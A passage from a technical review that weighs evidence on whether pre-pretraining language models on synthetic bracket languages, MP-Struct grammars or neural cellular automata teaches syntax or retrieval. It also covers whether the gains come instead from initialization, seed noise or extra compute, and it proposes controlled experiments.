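| MP-Struct Core | 16.2 ± 2.97 | 31% ± 5.5 | 0.764 |

MP-Struct encodes far more syntax than brackets do, and it saved as many training steps as k-Shuffle Dyck. But models trained on it first scored slightly lower on grammar than models that skipped the first training phase. Mita and colleagues conclude that MP-Struct mainly makes learning more efficient and does little for final grammatical ability. The syntax in the strings did affect the loss on C4, which got worse when they removed any one of Merge, Agree or Move from the generator.

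### Landmarks

Mita and colleagues suspected that models rely heavily on labels such as C and T. In English, C corresponds to words like "that", which open a clause, and T to tense and agreement. In MP-Struct these labels, which Mita and colleagues call functional landmarks, stand close to the places where a dependency begins or ends, so a model can use them to find the tokens it needs. k-Shuffle Dyck has no such landmarks. A closing round bracket may follow several identical open ones, and nothing in the string indicates which one it matches.

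MP-Struct Core is a reduced version of the generator, built to test the idea. It has one kind of bracket for the structure of the clause and four for dependencies: two for agreement, one for movement and one for the link between a determiner and its noun. It also has a separate marker for each layer of the clause. A string might begin `[ H_C (1 [ H_T (2`, where H_C and H_T are markers and the numbered brackets open dependencies. A comparison corpus with the same brackets, randomly interleaved and without markers, was less efficient than Core.

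This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the landmarks. As Mita and colleagues acknowledge, the markers enlarge the vocabulary and may change how predictable the strings are. Core also fixes the order of the clause layers, which the comparison corpus scrambles.

Core is also the counterexample to the C-RASP half of the expressivity hypothesis. Its rate differs from k-Shuffle Dyck's by 0.6, and each rate has a spread of about 3, so the result is best read as a tie, although Mita and colleagues describe Core as outperforming k-Shuffle Dyck. Even a tie counts against the hypothesis, which predicts that a language outside C-RASP should do worse.

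Core may also fail the hypothesis's other condition, that the language be hierarchical. The published procedure builds each clause from the same three layers and a few choices, then starts a new clause. No clause contains another, and the number of different clauses is finite, so a small finite-state machine could recognize the language. If the released code follows that procedure, a regular language with shallow nesting helped as much as a context-sensitive one.

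### Nonsense words and reversed English

Mita and colleagues used two further tests to look for a bias towards human-like structure. For the Jabberwocky test, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, they replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of C4 with other words of the same grammatical form, such as one plural noun for another, and kept the function words and word order. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on the nonsense, and measured how much higher the second model's loss was. The gap was smaller after MP-Struct than after k-Shuffle Dyck. They took this as a sign that the model relied more on structure and less on which words tend to occur together.

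The other test used "impossible" languages, made by distorting English in ways not found in any human language. When Mita and colleagues reversed the word order of every sentence, models first trained on k-Shuffle Dyck learned the result about as easily as normal English. This makes sense because reversing a valid k-Shuffle Dyck string and swapping its opening and closing brackets gives another valid string, so the language has no preferred direction. Reversed English was clearly harder than normal English for models first trained on MP-Struct, which moves phrases only to the left. Two other distortions, shuffling tokens within windows of 21 and putting a marker four words after each verb, did not separate models by what they were first trained on.

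MP-Struct therefore seems to give a model a directional bias like that of human language. But it brought no gain on BLiMP and no more savings than brackets did, so the savings probably come from something MP-Struct and brackets share, perhaps the need to connect distant tokens.

### A test with larger models and more text

Yamaguchi and colleagues had three reasons to doubt that the gains would survive in larger training runs. A bigger model might learn hierarchical structure from text alone. Code and mathematics, which C4 lacks, contain a lot of nesting and might make brackets redundant. The small batches and short runs of earlier work might also have produced an advantage that fades with more training.

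They trained models of 500 million, one billion and three billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. The first phase was again 500 steps, but the batches were so large that it took about 1.05 billion tokens, more than the whole of Hu and colleagues' 160-million-parameter experiment. The models trained on four mixtures of text:

- C4, which is entirely web text.
- Marin, which is 92.6% web text with some code and mathematics.
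- SmolLM3, with 15% code and mathematics, the largest share of the four.
- OLMo3, in which academic papers make up 12.6%.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested three model sizes on four mixtures, for twelve settings in all. In each, they compared a first phase of k-Shuffle Dyck against no first phase and against a text control, whose first phase was 500 steps of held-out text from the same mixture. At three billion parameters, they also tried MP-Struct Core and two tasks without a grammar.

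They scored every model on BLiMP, verbatim retrieval and ten general benchmarks of reading comprehension, science questions, commonsense reasoning and word prediction. To reduce noise, they averaged the difference from the plain model over six checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 10,000. They call a gain stable if this mean is larger than its standard deviation across the checkpoints, which is a looser standard than a significance test. The checkpoints come from one run, so they show how much a score varies during training, but not how much it would change with a different random seed.

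The table gives the results for the twelve settings. The last two columns are averages over all of them.

| Measure | Improved after brackets | Stable gains | Mean change, brackets | Mean change, text control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks | 11 of 12 | 10 | +1.2 points | +0.1 points |
| BLiMP | 9 of 12 | 1 | +0.7 points | +0.6 points |
| Retrieval loss | 12 of 12 | 7 | −0.055 | −0.015 |

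On the general benchmarks, the brackets clearly beat extra text. The biggest gains came on tasks where the answer depends on the preceding passage, such as LAMBADA, which asks for a passage's last word when that word is hard to guess from the final sentence alone. RACE, a set of school reading exams, also depends on a passage, but the gain across three seeds at three billion parameters was −0.1 points. The models got only about a third of the RACE questions right, so the test may have been too hard to show a difference.

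On BLiMP, extra text did nearly as well as brackets on average, and by the same rule it produced three stable gains while brackets produced one. That one gain, 4.1 points for the one-billion-parameter model on OLMo3, is also unconvincing. The plain model in that setting scored only 74.3%, three points below the smaller model on the same text, and extra text improved on it by 3.7 points. A weak baseline run explains the brackets' gain better than a head start in syntax does. This was also the only setting in which brackets worsened results on the general benchmarks.

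Yamaguchi and colleagues then extended training to 100 billion tokens for three-billion-parameter models on C4 and on Marin, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 75.5 billion tokens of Marin. The benchmark average was higher with brackets at all 14 measured points, by 1.0 on C4, 1.3 on Marin and 0.6 at seven billion parameters. On Marin, the bracket model did better after 63 billion tokens than the plain model did after 84 billion. BLiMP improved at only 4 of the 14 points, while retrieval improved at 10. So the general gain persists with longer training, even in runs where grammar scores are flat or falling.

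Code and mathematics did not make brackets redundant. Raising the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 before. If brackets helped mainly by teaching nested structure, they should have added less to a mixture with more nesting. Removing the web text, which left only code and mathematics, cut the gain to 0.2. It is unclear why two of the three OLMo3 models gained nothing, since OLMo3 has the same web share as the 17% mathematics mixture.

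### Cellular automata and duplicate removal

The clearest evidence against a grammatical explanation comes from data with no grammar. A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a grid of cells that changes step by step under a local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life, but a small neural network computes the rule. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposed using NCAs to generate pre-pretraining data.

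Lee and colleagues use a grid of 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states. For every sequence they draw a new, untrained network with random weights. At each step the network reads each cell and its eight neighbours and outputs that cell's next state, almost deterministically. Each 2 × 2 patch of cells becomes one token, so there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible tokens and each grid takes 36 tokens plus a marker at each end. The sequence lists the grids one after another. They keep only the sequences that a standard compression program cannot shrink to half their size, which removes the most repetitive ones.

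To predict a patch, a model has to use the same patch in the previous grid, 38 tokens back, and the eight patches around it. Each sequence has a new rule, so the model also has to infer the rule from earlier steps. The data has no nesting and no pairs of opening and closing symbols.

By training first on 164 million tokens of NCA data, Lee and colleagues lowered perplexity by up to 6% in three-billion-parameter models and matched the plain model's final perplexity with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens. On web text, starting with NCA data also worked better than starting with brackets or with ten times as much educational web text.

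To find which part of the network was responsible for the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset different weights after the NCA phase. Resetting the attention weights did the most damage. They also counted heads that do prefix matching, the first step in how an induction head works. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Models trained on NCA data had 22 times as many prefix-matching heads as models with random weights. Random weights produce hardly any, so the ratio makes the difference look larger than it is, and the study did not compare these heads with the ones that form after training on brackets. Still, the retrieval view predicts heads of this kind.

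Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the NCA data with the other tasks at three billion parameters, averaging over the four text mixtures.

| First phase | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| NCA | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

NCA data helped about as much as bracket data and gave the largest gain on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. The data in a first training phase therefore doesn't need a grammar to be useful, or apparently even to raise a model's grammar score.

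In the Set task from *Procedural Pretraining*, the model must remove duplicates from a list while keeping the order, so the input 7 3 7 5 should produce 7 3 5. Yamaguchi and colleagues say Set fails because the model only needs a running record of which tokens it has seen, whereas Brackets, Core and NCA data all require it to go back to a specific earlier position.

That account of Set is doubtful. To predict the 5 that follows 7 3, the natural way is to find the 3 in the input, move along the list and skip the second 7, which is a search for a specific position. Set may instead have failed because its input values appear to be random, which would make much of each sequence unpredictable. Hu and colleagues and Ri and Tsuruoka both found that training on random tokens did harm. The Set runs were also erratic. On SmolLM3 the loss of 8.0 points had a standard deviation of 9.3 across checkpoints,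 which looks more like a model slowly recovering from a bad start than one that lacks a particular skill.

The table has another weakness as evidence for retrieval. The three tasks that helped all raised the BLiMP average and the one that hurt lowered it, a pattern that supporters of the grammar view could also cite. NCA data, however, favour retrieval because they contain no syntax for a model to learn.

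### BLiMP scores across the studies

If training on brackets improves a model's syntax, the benefit should be easiest to see where the model has learned little syntax from text. One source of such cases is the poverty of the stimulus, Chomsky's argument that children hear too few examples of certain constructions to learn the rules for them, and so must have some of the grammar built in. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of four such constructions, with 500 pairs of sentences for each of nine subtypes.

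One construction is the yes/no question. "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not, because the auxiliary at the front has to come from the main clause, not from the nearest verb. Another is binding, the rule that makes "The boy said the girl likes herself" correct and "The boy said the girl likes himself" wrong. The other two are island constraints, which limit where a question word can come from, and the contraction of "want to" to "wanna".

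Transformers trained on 10 million words, roughly the low end of what a child hears by age five, did little better than chance on questions (55.7%) and binding (52.8%), both of which depend directly on hierarchical structure. The training text contained no direct examples of the tested constructions. These low scores left plenty of room for a syntactic head start to help.

Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of giving a small GPT-2 model a useful bias before or during training on a corpus of this size. One was to train it on shuffled brackets for 2,000 steps, another was to give its attention information about the parse tree, and the third was to make it favour recent tokens at first. Overall, the biases substantially improved general syntactic competence but did not consistently help with the four constructions, and different biases helped with different constructions. The bracket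 test may be a little unfair, since Hu and colleagues got the best transfer from only 500 steps.

The table compares the effect of a first phase on grammar scores in the four studies, in percentage points relative to a model without one.

| Study | Model and text | First phase | Change in grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 160M parameters, 0.65 billion tokens of C4 | k-Shuffle Dyck | +0.8 |
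| Hu and colleagues | same | Extra English | 0.0 |
| Mita and colleagues | 1B parameters, 0.8 billion tokens of C4 | k-Shuffle Dyck | +0.6 |
| Mita and colleagues | same | MP-Struct Core | +0.6 |
| Mita and colleagues | same | MP-Struct | −0.3 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 500M to 3B parameters, 21 billion tokens, four mixtures | k-Shuffle Dyck | mean +0.7, range −0.6 to +4.1 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | same | Extra text | mean +0.6, range −1.6 to +3.7 |
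| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3B parameters, 21 billion tokens, four mixtures | NCA | mean +1.3 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3B and 7B parameters, up to 100 billion tokens | k-Shuffle Dyck | up at 4 of 14 points, range −15.5 to +3.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | small GPT-2, 10 million words | Shuffled brackets, one of three biases | no consistent gain on the four constructions |

The average effect of k-Shuffle Dyck is similar in the three studies that used BLiMP, between 0.6 and 0.8 points. The results differ mainly in the control. Extra English added nothing in Hu and colleagues' experiment but almost as much as brackets in Yamaguchi and colleagues'. I give more weight to Yamaguchi and colleagues' result because it comes from twelve settings rather than one, but neither difference is far outside the noise.

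### What a flat average can hide

BLiMP covers twelve groups of constructions, so a real gain in one of them may not be noticeable in a single average. If the groups had equal weight, a six-point gain in one group and none in the others would raise the average by half a point. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs, the average fluctuated by about 1.5 points between checkpoints, so a half-point rise would go unnoticed.

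Much of the fluctuation comes from constructions that have little to do with brackets. Scores on quantifiers and words like "ever" varied by 5.7 points from checkpoint to checkpoint, compared with 1.5 for the morphology groups and 0.9 for syntax. After bracket training, the three-billion-parameter model on Marin lost 0.3 points overall, with a gain of 6.5 on "ever" and a loss of 8.7 on quantifiers. With a second random seed, the "ever" score fell and the quantifier score rose. Hu and colleagues' largest gain, 6.6 points, was on the "ever" category, so it is weak evidence.

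Yamaguchi and colleagues' breakdown does contain two possible hidden gains. One is in control and raising, which covers why "There seemed to be a problem" is fine and "There tried to be a problem" is not. Brackets raised this score in 9 of the 12 settings, stably in 7, by 1.2 points on average, while the text control's average gain was zero. The other is in anaphor agreement, the matching of "himself" or "herself" to an earlier noun. This score rose in all eight settings at one and three billion parameters, by 2.7 points on average, but fell in three of the four at 500 million.

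These are the two most favourable groups out of twelve, picked after seeing the scores, so at least one of the gains could easily be luck. Filler-gap dependencies, which resemble brackets more closely than either group, changed by −0.2 points on average. Even a real gain on anaphor agreement would not settle the argument, because matching "herself" to "the girl" takes some grammar but also requires finding an earlier noun, which, on the retrieval view, is what models learn from brackets.

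### The case that remains for grammar

Because BLiMP is noisy, the lack of stable gains is weak evidence that the models did not improve. A true improvement of 0.8 points, the size that Hu and colleagues reported, would usually fail a test that requires it to exceed a fluctuation of 1.5. Verbatim retrieval is a steadier measure, so part of the contrast between one stable gain and seven comes from the tests rather than the models.

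The result also depends on which checkpoints are scored. Hu and colleagues scored their models at the end of training, when the learning rate has dropped and the weights have settled. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged over the second half of training, when the learning rate is high until the last tenth. At the final step alone, their models trained on C4, the corpus that Hu and colleagues used, replicated the gain, with increases of 1.1, 1.7 and 3.8 points on BLiMP at the three sizes. But the gain is fragile, since the average over checkpoints is negative at 500 million parameters, and the longer run on C4 ended with the bracket model 15.5 points behind.

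The evidence for retrieval also has gaps. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one setting, Marin at three billion parameters, with three seeds. Brackets raised the benchmark average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while retrieval loss changed by −0.073, +0.014 and −0.040. With the second seed, the benchmark gain was as large as with the first, but retrieval got slightly worse. Similarly, at the end of the 100-billion-token run on C4, the benchmarks gained 1.6 points and retrieval loss rose by 0.008. If better retrieval caused the gains, retrieval loss should have fallen in both cases, unless the test is too crude to detect the improvement. It may be too crude, since most of the words it scores are not repeats.

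Yamaguchi and colleagues also arrived at the retrieval account after seeing which tasks worked. They sorted four tasks by whether they need a specific earlier position, and only Set does not. The retrieval account fits the results, but so would any other property that brackets, Core and NCA data share and Set lacks. It is also not obvious that predicting a bracket requires the model to find the matching bracket.

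I think the case against a broad gain in grammar is fairly good, mainly because extra text and NCA data raise BLiMP scores as much as brackets do. It is plausible that models learn to retrieve earlier tokens, but there is much less evidence for this.

### An experiment to separate the two

Every nested dependency involves an earlier token, so a first training phase that teaches nesting also gives the model some practice at retrieval. A useful experiment would therefore hold retrieval constant and vary only the nesting. One corpus would consist of nested pairs. A second would have the same symbols, distances between partners and number of open pairs at each point, but its pairs would cross at random. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) matched distances in this way but measured only perplexity. A third corpus, of ordinary text, would serve as a control.

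The tests would need to change too. The retrieval test should measure loss only on the second occurrence of the word list. The grammar test should use sentences where the nearest word gives the wrong answer, such as "The key to the cabinets is missing" against "The key to the cabinets are missing", along with the question and binding items of Yang and colleagues. If brackets teach syntax, models trained on the nested corpus should do better on the grammar test than those trained on the other bracket corpus, and the two should do equally well on word lists. If brackets teach retrieval, the two should do equally well on both tests and better than the text control on word lists.

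The experiment would also need more seeds than anyone has used. In the one setting with three seeds, the BLiMP gains from brackets were −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Detecting a 0.8-point difference between two corpora with reasonable confidence would take around ten seeds for each. At three billion parameters, one run of 21 billion tokens takes more than 1,100 GPU hours, so it makes sense to start with the smallest model, where the dispute began.

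## The view that the gains come from initialization, seeds and extra compute

A model can benefit from a first phase of training on brackets without keeping any skill from it, whereas the syntax and retrieval accounts both assume that it learns something there that it later uses on English. Its weights may be better scaled when training on text begins, or it may have had more training than the model it is compared with. Gains of around 1% in the loss may also come from a lucky run.

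### What a first phase changes besides knowledge

A new model's weights start as random numbers, and the researcher chooses how large they tend to be. Their scale matters because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. If the entries of the embedding are typically around 1 and the weights inside the layers around 0.02, the layers start with relatively little influence on the result, and part of the training goes into enlarging their weights. A first phase of training on brackets can enlarge them early, so the layers begin on English with better-sized weights whether or not any head has learned to match brackets.

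Most of these experiments also restart the learning-rate schedule and clear the optimizer's running averages of past updates when text training begins. The restart may help or hurt regardless of the data. The large saving from Hu and colleagues' English control suggests that it helped there. In Stern and colleagues' setup, a restart between two stretches of text made the final loss worse, so they trained their text control on a single schedule and recommend that others do the same. If restarts also hurt in some of the earlier studies, those studies compared brackets with a weakened text control.

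Adding 500 training steps on brackets before 10,000 on text also makes the run 5% longer. For the three-billion-parameter models of Yamaguchi and colleagues, the bracket phase added about 56 GPU hours to 1,136.

Training on random strings in Hu and colleagues' experiments involved the same restart and extra steps but still did harm, so these effects probably don't fully explain the gains. However, the harm may have outweighed any benefit from better-scaled weights.

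### Changing the scale of the embeddings

To test the role of scale, Stern and colleagues repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with cellular-automaton data. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on 164 million tokens of this data and then on about nine billion tokens of web text. Lee and colleagues had reported an 8.6% improvement in perplexity over a plain model. With the original initialization, Stern and colleagues got 5.4%, and they attribute the difference to details missing from the original paper, such as the exact shape of the network.

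In that initialization, the embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 and the transformer's layers have a standard deviation of 0.02. Stern and colleagues then drew the embeddings at 0.02 as well. This change alone improved the plain model by 9.0%, more than the NCA data had. When they made the same change to the NCA model, the two models were indistinguishable.

If the original plain model had a perplexity of 100, the original NCA model would be at 94.6, and both would be at about 91 with the smaller embeddings. The NCA phase therefore seems to have made up for part of a handicap that a better initialization removes altogether. Any repair must be in the layers, because the experiment discards the embeddings after the NCA phase and draws new ones at the same scale.

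Stern and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search again for the best number of NCA tokens under the new initialization, so a different amount might still have helped. They tried a third initialization scheme, which scales each weight matrix according to its dimensions and sets the output layer and the last step of every block to zero. It also narrowed the gap, though it was not the best of the three for this model.

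The result is less directly relevant to brackets. Hu and colleagues appear to have used the 0.02 scheme, and if so, oversized embeddings cannot explain their gain. Some other weakness of that scheme might, and the next experiment examines this possibility.

### Additive and compute-matched comparisons

Suppose a plain model reaches a loss of 3.000 after 100 hours of training on text, and would reach 2.990 after 105. A second model trains for 5 hours on brackets and then 100 hours on text, and reaches 2.995. In an additive comparison, both models get 100 hours of text, and the bracket training helps (2.995 against 3.000). In a compute-matched comparison, both models get 105 hours in total, and five more hours of text would have helped more than the brackets did (2.990 against 2.995).

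An additive gain shows that a model learns something from brackets, or at least ends up in a better state after training on them. A compute-matched gain would show that brackets are worth using even when the model could train on more text or repeat the same text instead. Hu and colleagues' savings already subtract the bracket steps. On their figures, bracket training should also help in a compute-matched comparison, so the choice of comparison does not by itself explain why Stern and colleagues disagree with them.

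In the additive experiments, Stern and colleagues trained a 336-million-parameter model on 50 million, 100 million or one billion tokens of web text, using the two earlier initialization schemes and the one that scales weights by matrix size. For each combination, they ran up to 30 trials to find good learning rates and batch sizes, with a language model proposing each new setting from the results so far.

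At 50 and 100 million tokens, both k-Shuffle Dyck and NCA data gave a lower loss than the best plain model under any initialization, so a better starting scale does not explain the whole gain when text is scarce. At one billion tokens, the gain disappeared under the matrix-scaled scheme, which worked best for every method at that size. The gain persisted under the other two schemes, so brackets still help at that size if the plain model is poorly initialized.

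The settings that won the search fit this pattern. For 100 million tokens of text, the best bracket phase was a billion tokens long. For a billion tokens of text, it was only five million tokens long, or about 20 steps, with a learning rate some 3,000 times smaller than in the text phase. Such a phase barely changes the weights, so the best setting was in effect to skip it.

Grammar scores did not improve even where the loss did. Stern and colleagues made 18 comparisons on BLiMP, across three initializations, three amounts of text and two kinds of synthetic data, and none showed a gain larger than the variation between seeds. With 50 million tokens and matrix-scaled initialization, the plain model scored 69.1% and the bracket model 68.8%. These results are hard to reconcile with a head start in syntax, which should show most clearly when a model has seen little text.

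### Spending a fixed budget

In the compute-matched experiments, Stern and colleagues fixed the total number of arithmetic operations and used 1%, 5% or sometimes 10% of them for the first phase. In one set, with unlimited text, they searched for the best model size separately for each method and budget. They measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text. The table gives means over three seeds.

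| First phase | 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Web text (C4), 1% | 0.9799 | 0.9232 | 0.8729 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| NCA, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| NCA, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |

No synthetic phase beat plain text at any budget. The gaps at 1% are tiny, and some are best read as ties. The search stopped once five proposals in a row failed to improve the loss by more than 0.001, and only 0.0008 separates 1% of brackets from plain text at the smallest budget. The bracket runs also had eight settings to tune in 30 trials, while the plain runs had four settings to tune in the same number. But the 1% improvement in loss that Hu and colleagues reported would be almost 0.01 here, and no improvement near that size appears.

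The plain model's loss fell by about 11% as its compute rose ninefold, so cutting its compute by 5% should raise the loss by about 0.27%, from 0.9794 to roughly 0.9820. The model that spent 5% of its compute on brackets reached 0.9828, so it did no better than a plain model would be expected to do with 5% less compute. This agrees with the additive result at a billion tokens.

Stern and colleagues also tested the case that should favour brackets most, in which only 100 million tokens of text are available. The plain model repeated this text until it had used its whole training budget, and it still had a lower loss than any model that used part of the budget for synthetic data. When the first phase took up 10% of the budget, BLiMP scores rose by 0.7 points after brackets, 0.9 after NCA data and 1.0 after DeclRef, a corpus in which names receive values and later passages refer back to them.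 Only the DeclRef gain was larger than the spread between seeds. DeclRef has nested scopes but is mainly meant to exercise recall. It did not beat plain text on loss either, which is some evidence against the idea that better practice at retrieval would make a first phase worthwhile.

The largest runs trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. In the synthetic runs, 500 million of those tokens were brackets or NCA data, and neither kind of data improved the loss. All the runs at this size were tuned less thoroughly, with only a small search over learning rates, but the search was the same for all three methods.

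### Six languages and three seeds

Hu and colleagues' 33% saving at one billion parameters came from a single run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the procedure many times to test how reliable such figures are. They trained models first on k-Dyck or k-Shuffle Dyck, with 64 or 128 kinds of bracket, and then on Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English or Finnish. The models had 154, 308 or 481 million parameters, excluding the embeddings, and used the Llama 3 or Gemma 3 tokenizer. Three random seeds for each combination gave 432 runs with a bracket phase. The phase lengths matched those in Hu and colleagues' main experiment.

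They measured the share of training tokens that the bracket phase saved, after deducting the bracket tokens themselves. If the bracket model ended up worse than the plain one, they measured how much sooner the plain model reached the bracket model's final performance and recorded that as a negative saving. The savings ranged from −33% to 32%, and the sign often depended on the seed. For one small Czech model, the same bracket phase gave savings of 19%, 1% and −11% with three different seeds.

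Each of the smallest models had 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and brackets. All three seeds showed a saving in 20 of them. The seeds disagreed in nearly half, and in a few the bracket phase did harm with all three seeds. All three seeds showed a saving in seven of the eight English combinations, compared with 13 of the 40 for other languages. Riazhskykh and colleagues say this confirms the earlier English results for small models.

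However, the English gains shrink in larger models. Each entry in the table is the average published saving over 12 runs, with three seeds for each of the four bracket languages.

| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Llama tokenizer | Gemma tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| 154 million | +18% | +7% |
| 308 million | +7% | +6% |
| 481 million | +1% | −4% |

All the models were trained on the same 655 million tokens of text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. It is unclear whether size or undertraining made them lose the benefit. Mita and colleagues found a saving of 29% at one billion parameters with three seeds and a similar amount of text, so a larger model does not always lose the benefit.

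In the largest English models with the Gemma tokenizer, the averages also combine opposite results from two seeds. The first seed gave a saving of 16% to 18% after all four bracket languages, and the second gave a loss of 17% to 22%. The bracket data are unlikely to be the cause, since all four languages gave similar results within each seed. The four bracket models with a given seed were probably measured against the same plain model. If that plain model happened to train badly, all four would appear to gain, and if it trained well, they would appear to lose. A small difference in model loss is enough, since late in training it amounts to thousands of steps.

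Riazhskykh and colleagues also looked for a link between the gains and the grammar of each language. They expected crossing brackets to help most with languages in which many dependencies cross, but found no stable correlation. They measured more than 20 linguistic properties and concluded that the gains have almost no relation to them. The exception was the smallest models with the Gemma tokenizer, whose gains had stable, significant correlations with several properties. For example, these gains were larger for languages with longer sentences and smaller for those with richer morphology. The test is weak because it covers only six languages and the gains are very noisy, but it gives little support to the idea that brackets transfer because they resemble the structure of the target language. With the Llama tokenizer, nested brackets usually did better than crossing ones, whereas under Hu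 and colleagues' expressivity hypothesis the crossing brackets of k-Shuffle Dyck should do better.

### Bracket numbers and digits

The Llama tokenizer gave consistent savings in 15 of its 24 combinations at the smallest size, and the Gemma tokenizer in only 5. This may be because they split up the brackets differently. Riazhskykh and colleagues write each bracket as a number, and with 128 kinds, 209 closes 81. Llama's tokenizer keeps each number whole, so the model has to learn 128 fixed pairs of tokens. Gemma's splits them into digits, so 81 becomes 8, 1 and 209 becomes 2, 0, 9.

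In the split version, one bracket occupies several positions, and its partner shares none of its digits. To predict the 2, 0, 9, a model has to work out the partner from the 8 and the 1 at two earlier positions, then produce it one digit at a time. Much of what the model learns may therefore be how to spell numbers. Because the numbers have two or three digits on average, a sequence of fixed length also holds fewer brackets, and so fewer long-distance links to learn from.

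Riazhskykh and colleagues did not test the effect of digits separately. The Gemma tokenizer also has a larger vocabulary, which makes the embedding table about twice as big, and either difference could matter. One could test this by giving every bracket its own token under both tokenizers and seeing whether the gap between them closes. Stern and colleagues give each bracket its own token, while Yamaguchi and colleagues use two tokens per bracket, so models in different studies learn rather different sequences from nominally the same language.

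### Gains that the loss may miss

One reply to these results is that validation loss is the wrong measure. It averages over every token, and most tokens in a web page do not depend on anything far back. If 2% of tokens did, and brackets lowered the loss on those by 0.1, the average would fall by only 0.002. That is about 0.0006 bits per byte, less than Stern and colleagues' search could detect. But the improvement could matter on a test that consists mainly of questions about a preceding passage.

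Yamaguchi and colleagues' gains on general benchmarks may fit this view, but extra training is unlikely to explain them, since the text control barely improved. In one long run, the bracket model's lead was also equivalent to about 20 billion tokens of text training, far more than the billion tokens of brackets it had trained on.

Stern and colleagues scored their own models on 22 benchmarks and mostly found no difference. In the 50-billion-token runs, the plain model scored 0.263 and the bracket model 0.262, where 0 is chance. The spread between seeds was about 0.009, so the test could easily have missed a gain of about a point, which is what Yamaguchi and colleagues found in models of similar size.

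However, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a single initialization scheme throughout. In Stern and colleagues' additive runs, initialization mattered for benchmarks as well as loss. After a billion tokens of text, the plain model scored 0.107, 0.110 or 0.121 depending only on its initialization. Brackets raised the middle score to 0.116, a smaller gain than switching to the best initialization gave. These differences are close to the noise, but nobody has shown that the downstream gains would survive a better initialization.

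### Initialization and mechanism together

A gain that depends on initialization could still come from transferred circuits. Suppose that training on brackets gives a model attention heads that find earlier tokens, and that a model with a good initialization learns such heads from text within the first few million tokens. The two models would perform equally well by the end of training, even though the bracket model might still be using the heads it formed on brackets. The closed gap at a billion tokens shows that an early advantage matters little by then, but it doesn't rule out transfer.

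The gains at 50 and 100 million tokens are larger than any tested initialization gave a plain model, which makes it more plausible that the models carry over a skill from the synthetic data. However, Stern and colleagues found that models quickly got worse at predicting that data once training on text began. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention weights did the most damage, but this result is ambiguous because a reset destroys the scale of the weights as well as anything they have learned.

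A better control would shuffle the numbers within each weight matrix after the bracket phase. Shuffling would preserve each matrix's overall scale but destroy whatever computation it had learned. If the shuffled model did as well on English as the intact one, scale would explain the gain. If it did no better than a plain model, the arrangement of the weights would have to matter. The experiment would need several seeds, a well-chosen initialization and a small amount of English training text, since there is still a gain to explain when text is limited.

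### Ablating a single trained model

Hu and colleagues' evidence for reuse compares heads within a trained model, so a poor plain model can't explain the difference between bracket heads and random ones. The seeds are a bigger problem. Drawing a hundred random sets of heads shows how much the heads of one model differ from each other, but not how the result would change in another training run. If the seed can turn a 16% saving into a 17% loss, it could also change which heads matter and how much.

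An ablation on one model is therefore a single observation, however many random sets it uses. A firmer result would need several models trained with a bracket phase and several trained without, since heads that are important for English may also be useful for brackets in a model trained without brackets. Repeating the test under an initialization that removes the gain would also be useful. If the bracket heads still mattered for English there, the model would be reusing them without benefiting, and the ablation could not explain why brackets help.

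## What a transformer has to compute to predict brackets

Training on brackets can transfer to English only the skills that help a model predict brackets. Hu and colleagues published the code that generates their k-Shuffle Dyck strings, so one can work out what the best possible predictor does and what information it needs from the earlier symbols.

### The best possible predictor

The generator adds one symbol at a time and counts the open brackets of each of the 64 kinds. The depth is the total number of open brackets. At depth 0 it opens a bracket of a random kind, and at depth 16 it must close one. At any other depth it opens or closes a bracket with equal probability. To close a bracket, it picks a kind at random from those with at least one open bracket, and each of these kinds is equally likely however many of its brackets are open.

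Suppose the open brackets are of kinds 3, 3 and 17. The next symbol is an opening bracket with probability 50%, shared equally among 64 kinds, which gives each about 0.8%. The other 50% goes to closing brackets, and since only two kinds are open, closing 3 and closing 17 get 25% each. The remaining 62 closing brackets get zero. In general, if m kinds are open and the depth is between 1 and 15,

P(open kind i) = 1/128  and  P(close kind i) = 1/(2m) if kind i is open, otherwise 0

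No predictor can have a lower expected loss than one that outputs these probabilities, because the generator itself uses them.

In k-Dyck, only the most recent open bracket can be closed, so the order of the open brackets matters. The table compares the two languages for the same three open brackets.

| Next symbol | k-Shuffle Dyck, any order | k-Dyck, opened in the order 3, 3, 17 | k-Dyck, opened in the order 17, 3, 3 |
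|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 64 opening brackets | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Closing 3 | 25% | 0 | 50% |
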